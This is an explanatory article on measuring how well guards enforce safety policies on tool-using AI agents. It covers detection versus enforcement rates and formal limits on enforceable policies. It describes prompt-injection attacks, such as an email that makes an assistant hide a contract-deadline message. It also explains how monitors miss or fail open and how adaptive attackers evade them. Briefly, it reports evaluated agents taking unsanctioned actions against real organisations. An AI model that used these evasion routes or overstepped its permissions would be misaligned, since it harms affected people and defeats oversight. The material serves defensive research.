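# Benchmarking the enforcement of safety policies in AI agents: telling real blocking from mere detection

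## Agents, guards and the attack success rate

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as functions that send an email or change a database record. A policy is a rule that states which actions the agent may take and under what conditions. A guard is any component that checks an agent's proposed action against a policy while the agent runs. Researchers compare guards using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks and attacks. Many benchmarks report whether the guard noticed a violation, but not whether the forbidden action still went ahead. Enforcement became a practical concern in 2026. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 test runs, and in 10 of them the agents AISI was evaluating used the internet access their testers had given them to take unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

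### The path of a tool call

A language model only produces text. For it to act, another program, called the harness, has to read that text, carry out any tool calls in it and return the results to the model.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange between an application and a model into five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools it could call. The model replies with a tool call, a structured message with a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the corresponding code, sends the output back to the model in a second request, and receives either a final answer or further tool calls. In Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*, the model likewise returns a structured call and the developer's code runs the function.

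Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's invoice of €200. The model calls a tool that reads the invoice, and the harness returns the text. The model then proposes a transfer of €200 to the account number on the invoice. No money has moved yet, because the transfer exists only as structured text inside the harness. When the harness passes the call to the bank and the bank executes it, the action commits, meaning it takes effect outside the agent. A refusal prevents the payment only if it comes before the commit; after that, someone has to recover the money.

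*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something in the environment. The invoice reader is a retrieval tool and the transfer is an execution tool. Policies mostly concern execution tools, but retrieval also matters for a guard because it is how outside text reaches the model. A single model reply can contain several tool calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will, so a guard that examines only the first call lets the others take effect unchecked.

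### Where a guard can sit

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places safeguards across an agent's whole working cycle: input filters, plan checks, permission gates and isolation when the agent acts, and tamper-evident logs throughout. Four positions matter most for determining whether an action happened.

An input guard checks the user's request and the text that tools return before the model sees either. It checks only this text, which doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do. The model may mistakenly make a forbidden transfer after reading a harmless email, or do nothing in response to a suspicious one.

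A guard on the proposed call sits in the harness, between the model's reply and the execution of the code. It receives the tool's name and exact arguments, and it can still prevent the commit. Ordinary software practice already allows for a check at this point. In the loop that Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* teaches, the application inspects and validates each request before running the function. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company, which develops the Claude models, built as such a guard for its own test environments. When the classifier flags an attempt to break out of the environment, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

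Below the harness, the operating system can block an action even if the harness has allowed it. For example, a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment, may have no network connection. Enforcement at this level matters most for agents with very general tools. If a tool runs any script the model writes, the proposed call may look like routine data processing, but the operating system can still block the script when it tries to open a connection. However, controls at this level are poor at distinguishing content by its meaning. A network rule can block an address, but it can't detect whether the body of an email contains someone's medical history.

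A guard that reads the log has the fullest view of what the agent does but the least power to block it. If it reads the log while the agent is running, it can stop the next call but not the one it has just read. AISI's security team noticed its incident this way, through unusual outbound traffic, and AISI concluded that monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. A review after the run can't stop anything in that run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out of such a review, which found that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

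### An assistant with three rules

A small example from Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical paper on guards for tool-using agents, is enough to raise most of the difficulties. An assistant acts for a user through two main tools, one that sends an email to a recipient and one that transfers an amount of money to a recipient. It works under three rules:

- **The personal-data rule.** The assistant never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
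- **The transfer cap.** The total that the assistant transfers to any one recipient in a day never exceeds a fixed amount.
- **The revocation rule.** Once the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing further.

A guard has to remember only one fact to enforce the revocation rule, but to enforce the transfer cap it needs a running total for each recipient and day, and a clock that the agent cannot tamper with. If the cap is €500, transfers of €300 and €150 to the same person on the same day are allowed, but a further €100 is a violation, even though it is the smallest of the three. The total must count only committed transfers. If the guard blocks the €100 transfer, the total stays at €450, and a later transfer of €50 is within the rule.

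Unlike these two rules, the personal-data rule requires judgement about language. Looking up the recipient on a list is easy, but whether a paragraph contains personal data depends on its meaning, and Ray treats this as a question that only a fallible judge can answer. A guard can easily find a passport number, but it will sometimes misjudge a sentence that identifies a colleague by job title and then mentions an illness.

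### Prompt injection

An agent can break any of these rules by accident or because somebody has steered it. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text the model reads, such as an email or web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AgentDojo* that language models are vulnerable because they operate directly on text and have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Kim and colleagues call the attack direct when the attacker controls part of the user's own input, and indirect when the attacker leaves the instructions in a page or document that the agent later retrieves. An indirect attack requires no access to the agent itself.

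*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example. A user asks an assistant to check the inbox for urgent messages. One message looks like marketing but contains instructions to mark a different email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the assistant does both, and the user receives a summary with no sign that anything is missing.

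The harmful call in this attack marks a message as read, which an email assistant does routinely. None of the three rules above forbids it, so a guard that enforced all of them perfectly would still let the attack through. An attack that succeeds without breaking the policy does not count as an error by the guard.

### Counting successes and errors

The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is judged to have been achieved. Whoever builds the test must decide what counts as a case, what counts as the goal, and who or what does the judging. In AgentDojo, a case pairs one user task with one attacker goal, and a fixed program judges the outcome with a state check, which inspects the simulated environment after the run. Other tests use an adjudicator, a language model that reads the record of the run. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes try several attacks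 on each pair and count a success if any of them works, which can raise the rate but never lower it.

Dziemian and colleagues instead divided successful attacks by attempts, using a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack had to trigger the harmful action and leave no trace in the agent's final answer. Debenedetti and colleagues reported in 2024 that attack success on AgentDojo fell to 8% with a separate attack detector in place. That 8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% measure different things. The AgentDojo figure is the share of a fixed set of cases in which a chosen attack succeeded despite a defence, while the competition figure depends on how skilled the participants were and how often they tried again.

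A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is weak. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked on them. For example, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models, all now long superseded, in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*. Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average attack success rate, 19%, but it also completed none of its ordinary tasks.

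For this reason a test needs to report task success next to attack success. AgentDojo measures benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody is attacking, and utility under attack, the share of attack cases in which the agent solves the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects. Zhang and colleagues combine task success and attack success into one score by multiplying task success without attack by one minus the attack success rate. Mixtral-8x7B scores zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the best score, 43.56%, but the ranking alone does not show that most attacks on it succeeded. It completed every ordinary task, and the attacks succeeded 56.44% of the time on average.

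These measures describe the agent and its defences as a whole. The errors of the guard itself need their own count, and there are two kinds. A miss is a violating action that the guard lets through, and a false block is a permitted action that the guard stops. Ray expresses the corresponding rates as conditional probabilities, here for a guard that blocks everything it flags:

- miss rate = P(guard does not flag the action | the action breaks the policy)
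- false-block rate = P(guard flags the action | the action is permitted)

The miss rate is a share of the rule-breaking calls and the false-block rate is a share of the permitted ones, so both can be low even when most blocked calls are legitimate. Suppose the email and payments assistant proposes 1,000 calls, of which 20 break a rule. The guard stops 18 of those 20, a miss rate of 10%, and 49 of the 980 permitted calls, a false-block rate of 5%. Of the 67 calls it stops, 49 are legitimate, so a user who checks a blocked call will find nothing wrong almost three times out of four.

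Miss rates and attack success rates cannot be converted into each other, because misses are counted per action and attack success per case. An attack that needs two forbidden transfers fails if the guard stops either one, so a guard with a fair number of misses may still defeat it. Published error rates can also measure different things. The false negatives and false positives in ASB refer to compromised and clean data, so they measure a filter on what the agent reads and do not directly measure the actions it takes.

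### Three recurring test suites

**AgentDojo** simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. It combines 97 user tasks with the attacker goals for the same environment, which gave 629 attack cases in its first version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number at over 900. The 2024 scores are out of date, but researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on it.

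**ASB** covers ten scenarios, including e-commerce, finance and autonomous driving, with one agent for each and 400 attack tools. Its attacks include planted text in tool results, false entries in the agent's memory and hidden triggers in its standing instructions. ASB counts an attack as successful when the agent calls the attacker's tools, whereas AgentDojo checks the state of the environment.

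**τ²-bench** (tau2-bench) has no attacker. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) have an agent handle customer service for a shop, an airline or a telecom company. The agent must follow a written policy while helping a user played by another language model. In the telecom setting, the user also has tools and can, for instance, switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a retail or airline task counts as solved if the database is correct after the conversation and the agent has told the user everything required, while telecom tasks are checked only on the final state.

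τ²-bench has more long stretches of legitimate work under a detailed policy than the attack suites do, so a guard's false blocks can show up as unsolved tasks. Tasks can also fail because the simulated user makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues found such errors in 40% of conversations in the older retail setting and 16% in telecom, with critical errors in 12% and 6% respectively. A tester therefore has to run the same tasks without the guard before attributing any drop in task success to the guard.

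## Detecting a violation and stopping it

The miss rate in the previous section was based on the assumption that a guard blocks everything it flags, but many guards don't. Some code has to read the flag and withhold the tool call. If that code is missing or fails, the forbidden action takes effect even though the guard correctly logged a warning.

### Two rates

Keeping the verdict apart from its effect takes two numbers:

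- The **detection rate**, d, is the share of violating actions that the guard flags before they commit.
- The **enforcement rate**, e, is the share of flagged violating actions that the guard or the harness then prevents from committing.

The guard stops a share d × e of all violations, so its miss rate is 1 − d × e. Suppose the payments assistant attempts 100 transfers above the cap and the guard flags 90 of them. If the harness withholds every flagged call, 10 transfers commit. If it withholds half of the flagged calls, 55 commit. In log-only mode, where the guard records its flags but every action proceeds, all 100 commit, as they would with no guard. A reader who sees only the attack success rate therefore cannot distinguish a good detector with no power to block from a guard that detects nothing.

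Because d and e are multiplied, the benefit of raising d depends on e. Raising d from 0.90 to 0.95 stops five more transfers in every 100 when e is 1, and none when e is 0. An operator may use log-only mode to see how many permitted actions a new rule would stop before enforcing it, but the results are evidence only about d.

### Switching the halt on and off

Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, experimentally separated the rate of detecting violations from the rate of stopping them. The agents followed Reflexion, a design in which a model drafts a plan, criticises its draft and revises it. The model can warn in its critique that a step looks dangerous, so the critique also serves as a safety audit. In the ordinary version of the loop, the controller, the part of the harness that decides whether to continue, passes the critique to the next round of planning but never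 halts because of it. Wang attributes this to the loop's designers, who wanted better task performance and did not have attackers in mind.

The experiment kept the auditor, the tasks and the attacker's goals fixed and changed only whether a safety flag halted the run or was just logged. The main attacks wrote one malicious step into the agent's plan, and a program put the step back each time the agent revised the plan. Some versions added a note that the step was essential to the task, and others presented it as error handling or as part of the agent's authorised role. Two language models judged from the final plan whether the attack had succeeded.

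In pooled runs that included open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), the attack success rate was 48.3% with halting off and 10.8% with halting on. Wang also ran five closed models on 50 tasks, repeated the test on 200 tasks, and tried three of the models on attacker goals from AgentDojo. Each cell below gives the attack success rate with halting off, then on.

| Model | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | AgentDojo goals |
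|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% → 2.0% | 60.6% → 1.0% | not run |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% → 0.0% | 48.1% → 0.1% | 50.7% → 2.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.7% → 0.0% | 43.7% → 0.4% | 43.7% → 2.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 41.4% → 0.0% | 62.2% → 31.7% | not run |
| Grok-4 | 26.4% → 0.9% | 83.0% → 0.6% | 76.8% → 47.3% |

The controller halted only 4 of the 250 runs that contained no attack, each time because the plan included cautious wording such as an instruction to verify the user's permission.

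According to Wang, all of the remaining 10.8% in the pooled set came from open-weight runs in which no flag triggered a halt. In a separate test of ten open-weight models as auditors, when attacks used the wordings the auditor was least likely to detect, 16% got past Gemma-3-12B and 99% got past R1-Llama-70B. Halting on every flag does not help with R1-Llama-70B, because it raises almost none.

### Verdicts that the harness cannot read

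The two high figures in the table, for Grok-4 on AgentDojo goals and Grok-4.3 on the 200 tasks, need a different explanation, because both models had near-zero attack success elsewhere once halting was on. The log contains no halt signal in 87% of Grok-4's AgentDojo runs with halting on, compared with 34% on the 50 tasks. Wang attributes this to hedged critiques that the parser, which extracts a verdict from the auditor's text, could not turn into a yes or a no.

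A missing halt signal could have two causes. If the critique clearly warned of danger in a format the parser did not recognise, the auditor detected the attack but the harness failed to act, which lowers e. If the critique contained no verdict, the auditor failed to detect the attack, which lowers d. The main experiments stored whether each round produced a halt signal but not the text of the critiques, so their records cannot show which fault occurred.

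As a remedy, Wang trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to read a critique and answer either "halt" or "continue". On ambiguous critiques (hedged, self-contradictory or malformed), a controller built from keyword rules let 15.0% of attacks through. Qwen2.5-7B with a suitable prompt and no extra training let through 2.63%, and the trained version let through 0.71%. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing keyword rules with a language model rather than from training it.

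The trained controller failed badly on one class of critique, which Wang calls scope confusion. It let no attacks through, but it also halted every benign run. The untrained version let through 3% of attacks in that class and halted no benign runs.

The training rewards probably explain this. The controller earned 10 points for a correct halt and 5 for a correct decision to continue, and lost 3 for a false halt and 10 for a missed one. If p is the chance that a halt is correct, halting earns 13p − 3 points on average and continuing earns 5 − 15p, so halting is better whenever p is above 2/7, or about 29%. More than half of the training cases called for a halt, so when a critique gives no usable information, the best strategy is to halt every time.

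It is also unclear whether the controller would help Grok-4. Wang trained and tested the controller on synthetic critiques because the real ones were no longer available. The training data also labelled an attack as a reason to halt only if the original auditor had flagged it. The controller can therefore learn to act on warnings more reliably, which raises e, but it cannot learn to catch attacks that the auditor missed.

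### Why the published bound fails

Alongside the experiment, Wang derives a lower limit on attack success:

- attack success rate ≥ 1 − d × e

With halting off, e is near zero and the lower limit is near 100%, but the measured rate was 48.3%. With halting on, e is 1 and the lower limit is 1 − d, or 29% for the reported detection rate of 0.71, but the measured rate was 10.8%. The paper marks the prediction as confirmed, even though both measured rates are below their limits.

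Wang attributes the 48.3% to runs in which the agent stopped on its own, making e small but not zero. The arithmetic does not support this. Setting 1 − 0.71 × e equal to 0.483 gives e = 0.517 / 0.71, or about 0.73. An enforcement rate of 0.73 would mean that the loop already acted on most of its flags and that better detectors would help considerably, but Wang argues the opposite on both points. The appendix Wang cites for an estimate of e does not contain one.

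The proof's error is its assumption that a malicious step always causes harm once it reaches execution. Attacks also fail for reasons unrelated to the guard. With halting off, so that no flag could stop an attack, the attack that described its step as essential succeeded 72.4% of the time, while one that replaced the task's goal succeeded 4.2% of the time. Attack success also depends on the agent's design. It was 64% in the Reflexion loop and 50% in ReAct, where the model writes out its reasoning before each action. Wang reports that the model often identified the inserted step as out of place in this reasoning.

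The formula therefore needs a third quantity. Let q be the chance that an attack works when nothing opposes it. An attack succeeds if it would have worked and the guard does not stop it. If those two events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

- attack success rate = q × (1 − d × e)

When e is 0, the right-hand side equals q, so a log-only run measures q directly. In the pooled set, q is 0.483. With d = 0.71 and e = 1, the formula predicts an attack success rate of 14.0% with halting on. The measured rate is 10.8%, and its 95% confidence interval of 7% to 15% is compatible with the prediction.

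This version also assumes that all three quantities refer to whole attack cases. Wang defines d for a single round of critique, but the agent goes through several rounds, and each gives the auditor another chance to catch the attack. If the auditor caught 71% of attacks in each of three independent rounds, only 0.29³, or 2.4%, would get past all three. Real rounds are not independent, because the same model rereads much the same step, but a per-round rate still understates the chance that the auditor flags an attack at least once.

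The auditor seems to flag attacks more often when they would otherwise succeed, so the assumption that flags are independent of an attack's prospects looks wrong. On the 50 tasks, 26.4% of attacks on Grok-4 succeeded without halting, and 34% of the runs with halting on produced no halt signal. If flags were independent, 9.0% of attacks would still have succeeded, but only 0.9% did. On the AgentDojo goals, the same calculation gives a 67% success rate, but the measured rate was 47.3%. This may be because the auditor has less to flag when the agent has already dropped or neutralised the malicious step, and those attacks fail anyway. The d in the formula should therefore be the detection rate among attacks that would otherwise succeed.

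Finally, the formula assumes that turning on the halt changes nothing else, so the agent does not retry by another route and the attacker does not adapt. Wang tested the assumption about the attacker. A guard that halted whenever the plan departed too far from a clean one, combined with the self-audit, held attack success to 1.1% against fixed attacks. An attacker who generated eight variants of each attack evaded it in 56% to 60% of cases. Evasion did not always lead to a successful attack, and attack success ranged from 2.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.2% on Claude Opus 4.7.

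### An attacker with access to the plan

The attacker in these experiments can edit the agent's plan and restore the edit after every revision, which someone who can only plant text in an email or a web page cannot do. When Wang delivered the attacks through tool outputs instead, they succeeded in 2 of 110 runs (1.8%) with halting off and 1 of 111 (0.9%) with it on. There were too few successes to show whether halting helps against indirect prompt injection. The AgentDojo results in the table also come from edits to the plan. Wang took 27 attacker goals from AgentDojo but kept the same loop and attacks, so the results are not comparable with other published AgentDojo scores.

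Part of the improvement follows from the scoring method, which counts every blocked run as a failed attack, regardless of what the plan contained or why it was flagged. A controller that halted every run would therefore score 0% attack success. Indiscriminate halting doesn't explain the result here, because the controller wrongly halted 4 of 250 runs on ordinary tasks.

The experiment doesn't measure e either, because it sets e to 0 in one condition and, wherever the parser can read the verdict, to 1 in the other. The comparison measures how often the auditor flags attacks that would have worked. In the pooled set, this is 1 − 10.8/48.3, or about 78%.

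### Frameworks that already block

The claim that e is near zero by default is based on Wang's reading of the code of AutoGen 0.2.38 and LangChain 0.2.16, old releases of two widely used agent frameworks. In both, a critic's message becomes input for the next step, and the rules for stopping depend on other things, such as a limit on the number of rounds or the literal word "TERMINATE". In imitations of the two frameworks, attack success was 74% and 83%. Adding custom code that halted on a flag reduced it to 24% and 31%.

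Some current products can make a flag trigger a halt, contrary to Wang's further conclusion that no deployed framework provides a way to do so. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes hooks, which are checks that the user attaches to fixed points in the agent's loop. A hook that runs before a tool call can deny the call. LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware* pauses the agent before any tool on a chosen list runs, and skips the call if the reviewer rejects it. OpenAI offers a similar approval step. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security plugin for the agent gateway OpenClaw. The plugin blocks forbidden commands, file paths and network addresses before the call executes.

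A narrower version of the claim still holds. These controls do nothing until someone configures them, and a self-critique loop with nothing attached to it still has an e of zero. Even a configured hook can fall short of e = 1. By default, if a Claude Code hook crashes, times out or returns output that the program cannot parse, the tool call goes ahead, subject to the normal permission checks. Anthropic warns that a mistyped file path is enough to let everything through. This default gives a shipped product the same weakness seen with Grok-4's unreadable verdicts, because the harness treats a missing answer as permission. Users can now set a hook to block when it fails.

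*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the operating system's kernel because a hook on tool calls cannot monitor what a script does while it runs. Each rule specifies whether a match should block the action, kill the process or only notify the agent, so the same violation can be detected with full enforcement or none.

A check can also detect a violation too late to prevent it. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, explains that checks on the user's input run in parallel with the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have run tools when the check detects a violation. The run then stops with an error, and the log would show a detected violation and a halted agent even if the agent had already sent a payment. Developers can make the agent wait for the input check, or add a check that runs before each call to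 a tool. These tool checks do not cover some built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands.

### Flags that come too late or too early

A flag raised after the commit is useful only for investigating what happened, so d does not count it. Ordinary detection scores usually do count it, because they credit a guard for flagging a bad run at any point.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, built a benchmark to measure this timing. It contains 9,429 recorded runs of coding agents, which language models generated from 127 patterns of real incidents, such as stolen credentials and deleted databases. For each bad run, an annotation marks the first step that breaks the rules. A guard reads the run one step at a time and cannot look ahead. Three measures describe its timing:

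- The **early intervention rate** is the share of detected bad runs in which the first flag comes at the first bad step or at most three steps later.
- The **intervention gap** is the average number of steps from the first bad step to the first flag. It is negative if the flag comes early.
- **Tokens saved** is the share of the text from the first bad step onward that the agent would not have acted on had the flag halted it. Runs with a premature flag do not count.

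Felicia and colleagues compared four guards on 108 bad runs and 108 clean ones that had played no part in the guards' development.

| Guard | Bad runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 steps |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 steps |
| 23 categories of constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 steps |
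| Patterns, then language model | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 steps |

The text patterns flagged almost as many bad runs as the language model did, but their timing was no better than flagging at a random step, which would give an early intervention rate of 0.24. Felicia and colleagues call this the Forensics Trap. The patterns mostly flagged too early, on harmless code that happened to match, although the name suggests late flags. The language model's flags saved 91.2% of tokens.

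The scoring rule in Wang's experiment rewards premature flags. If a guard halts a run five steps before a violation would have occurred, a test that counts every blocked run as a failed attack gives the guard full credit. The pattern matcher would score well on such a test even though it also halts 78% of clean runs.

For irreversible actions, a window of three steps is too lenient. If the first bad step deletes a database, a flag two steps later counts as early intervention but comes too late to prevent the deletion. The results also depend heavily on the test set. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, built from the same templates as the development data, the language model flagged only 62% of bad runs. Its early intervention rate was 0.59, or 0.34 with a one-step window. Felicia and colleagues don't report the rate for flags at the first bad step alone, which matters most for prevention. They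 consider the smaller set the fairer test, because the shared templates made the larger set's clean runs unusually hard for the language model.

Multiplying the early intervention rate by the share of bad runs flagged gives the share of all bad runs that the guard flagged in time. This is 85% on the smaller set and 37% on the larger one. Both figures measure only detection, because the runs were recordings and the flags did not stop any of them.

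### Why detection rates and attack reductions need separate rankings

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) places fake tools and fake credentials among the real ones and checks the values in each call, such as account numbers, against an approved list. It raises an alarm if the agent uses one of the fakes or a value that isn't on the list. On GPT-4o-mini, it raised an alarm in 117 of the 129 attacks that the agent carried out (90.7%).

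The results for two rival guards, MELON and PromptArmor, instead measure how far they reduce attack success. MELON reruns the agent's actions with key data hidden and checks whether its behaviour changes, while PromptArmor uses a second language model to check whether each tool output contains an injection. Rassul and Rashid judged that these results measure a different property and left them out of their comparison table. The table covers false alarms, languages tested, overhead and the need for extra model calls or labelled data. MELON has a false-alarm rate of 9.28% and doubles the computation, while PromptArmor's rate is below 1%. AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs, all on GPT-4o-mini.

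The formula above shows why they were right to keep the results apart. A guard lowers attack success from q to q × (1 − d × e), and a detection rate gives only d. With 10% of attacks succeeding unopposed and a guard that flags 90.7% of those, attack success falls to about 0.9% if every alarm halts the run in time, but stays at 10% if the alarms are only logged. Rassul and Rashid do not report attack success with AgentShield's alarms connected to a halt.

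Reductions in attack success are not always comparable with each other either, because they depend on q. Rassul and Rashid measured attack success without a defence at 10.0% on GPT-4o-mini and 1.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. A guard that stops 90% of working attacks would lower the first figure by 9 percentage points and the second by 1.6, although it is equally effective in both cases. Dividing the reduction by q removes this effect if the guards face the same attacks.

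Detection rates also depend on which attacks are counted in the denominator. Over all attempts, AgentShield's detection rate on GPT-4o-mini was 35.6%, because most attacks never induced the agent to do anything suspicious. The same guard can therefore appear in a ranking at 36% or at 91%, depending on the denominator. Even the number of successful attacks varies within the paper. Rassul and Rashid report that AgentShield caught all 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, but their test of another defence, also with 512 runs per condition, lists no successful attacks on that model even without a defence. The two counts must use different definitions of success or different attacks. To rank guards fairly, a tester would have to run each one on the same attacks in log-only mode and again with its halts in force, using one definition of success throughout.

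## Which policies a guard can enforce

A test should not count a violation against a guard if no guard could have prevented it. Some rules cannot be enforced by any guard at the moment of the tool call, while a short program can enforce others without error. Computer security researchers worked out most of the boundary between enforceable and unenforceable rules decades before language-model agents existed.

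### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, considered computers shared by people with different security clearances. Any user could write and run programs, and some users might be hostile. The report proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised uses. It has three requirements:

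- The system always invokes it, with no exempt route.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed all three. It suspended its memory checks while its supervisor program was working on a user's behalf, it and its supporting software contained at least 200,000 instructions, and test teams had repeatedly broken into it.

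The same requirements apply to an agent's guard. An agent can bypass a guard on tool calls if one of the tools runs scripts with their own network connection. The guard is not tamper-proof if the agent can edit its rules or reset its clock. A list of explicit rules can meet the third requirement, but a language model used as a guard cannot, because nobody can check its behaviour on every possible input. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for agents, with a benchmark policy of 24 rules. The proof checker Lean has verified that no finite sequence of actions allowed by those rules can violate any of seven safety conditions.

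Anderson also warned that when a test team fails to break into a system, the system's security remains unknown. A benchmark has the same limitation, since a guard that stops 500 attacks may still miss the next one. A proof can cover untested cases, but only if its assumptions hold. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that its monitor upholds the policy whatever the model proposes, if every action passes through the monitor and the monitor correctly identifies what each action does. For a guard of this kind, those two assumptions most need testing.

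### Rules that break at a definite moment

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a program step by step and can do nothing but halt it. A rule is a safety property if every violation occurs within a finite number of steps and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. The steps up to and including the violation form a bad prefix. Under a daily cap of €500, transfers of €300, €150 and €100 to one person on the same day are a bad prefix, because no later action undoes the breach.

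The limit exists because a monitor can observe only the run so far, not the future or other runs that might have happened. Schneider gives the example of a rule that every customer who pays eventually receives the service. A customer who has waited a year may still be served tomorrow, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

Rules about information flow are unenforceable for a different reason. Suppose an assistant declines a meeting, and the policy says that the user's medical records must not influence its replies. A single run doesn't show whether the assistant would have written something else if the records had been different. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example, which forbids sending any message after reading a file. That rule prevents leaks through messages, but it also blocks harmless messages.

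A guard that works by halting the agent can't enforce every safety property. For example, a rule that the agent must answer a customer within 60 seconds is a safety property because it is broken at a definite moment, but time keeps passing after the guard halts the agent. Schneider points out that a guard can enforce a similar limit counted in execution steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

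*VIGIL* (2026) applies Schneider's result to rules that cover an agent's whole run. Because the record of the run is finite at any moment, the system can make each decision with one query to an automated logic solver.

### Soundness and transparency

A guard that blocks every action will never let a violation through, so a useful definition of enforcement needs a second condition. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, required both of the following:

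- **Soundness:** no violating trace commits, where a trace is a sequence of actions.
- **Transparency:** the guard does not alter a compliant trace.

*Edit Automata* (2003), an earlier report by the same researchers, calls soundness without transparency "conservative enforcement". A mechanism that outputs nothing can conservatively enforce any property the report considers.

Ligatti and colleagues let a transparent monitor replace a trace with an equivalent one. Ray uses a stricter version, in which the monitor must let through each action of a compliant trace unchanged when the agent proposes it.

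A sound guard has no misses on any possible trace, but a transparent guard can still make false blocks, because transparency covers only traces that are compliant throughout. If the agent proposes a transfer above the cap and the guard then blocks everything for the rest of the day, the guard is still transparent. A test that counts individual actions would record each permitted action the guard blocked as a false block.

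### Ray's theorem

Ray's Theorem 1 identifies the policies that a guard can enforce both soundly and transparently if it has to decide before each action commits. The guard is a deterministic program with a fixed set of states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters, which may include one for each recipient. Four symbols describe the problem:

- P is the policy, written as the set of all infinite traces that it permits.
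- Good(P) is the set of finite traces that contain no bad prefix.
- T is the set of tests the guard can apply to data and counters, such as whether two names match or a total is below a limit.
- Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts that the guard can request from outside, and the theorem assumes that every answer is correct.

RA[T; Π] stands for everything that a program with these resources can recognise. For any policy that permits at least one trace, the theorem states:

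- P is enforceable ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

In words, the rule must break at a definite moment, and the guard must have enough memory and information to recognise that moment.

Ray proves that these conditions are sufficient by building the guard. The guard runs the program that recognises good traces, and it blocks any action that would create a bad prefix. It is sound because the committed trace always stays good. It is also transparent, because a compliant trace never contains a bad prefix and so the guard never interferes with it.

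The proof of necessity is by contradiction. Suppose a guard enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace x violates the policy, although every finite prefix of x can be extended to a compliant trace. If the agent proposes the actions of x one at a time, then at each step the guard has received the same actions as it would on some compliant trace, so transparency requires it to allow the latest one. It therefore allows all of x, which contradicts soundness. The memory condition follows because the guard itself recognises compliant traces, allowing every action of a compliant trace and stopping any other trace at the first violation.

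Ray's written version of this second argument contains an error. Ray defines a guard as sound if no committed trace contains a bad prefix, then claims that x contains one, although x has none by construction. Under that definition, a guard that allows everything would be sound and transparent for any rule without bad prefixes, so the theorem would be false. The proof works if soundness also rules out infinite traces that break the policy without a bad prefix, as it does in the definition by Ligatti and colleagues.

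A guard cannot enforce more policies by replacing actions with safer ones or by deciding at random. It must still pass every compliant trace unchanged, so the same argument applies.

### A payment and its confirmation

Ray illustrates the boundary with the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Suppose the assistant proposes to pay the plumber €200. When the guard has to decide, it cannot tell whether the assistant will later send the plumber a confirmation. If it allows the payment, the assistant may never send one, which would break the rule, so the guard is not sound. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an assistant that would have complied, so it is not transparent.

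A guard that can hold actions back avoids this dilemma. Ligatti and colleagues model such guards as edit automata, which can suppress an action and insert it later. The guard returns a success message for the payment but keeps the payment in a buffer. When the agent sends the confirmation, the guard releases both. If the agent doesn't send it, the payment stays in the buffer, so the rule holds either way.

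*Edit Automata* proves that a monitor that cannot delay actions, and so must pass each action of a compliant trace before considering the next, can enforce only safety properties, whatever other editing powers it has. The result assumes that the program can attempt any sequence of actions. A guard faces the same constraint when a payment takes effect as soon as the guard allows it.

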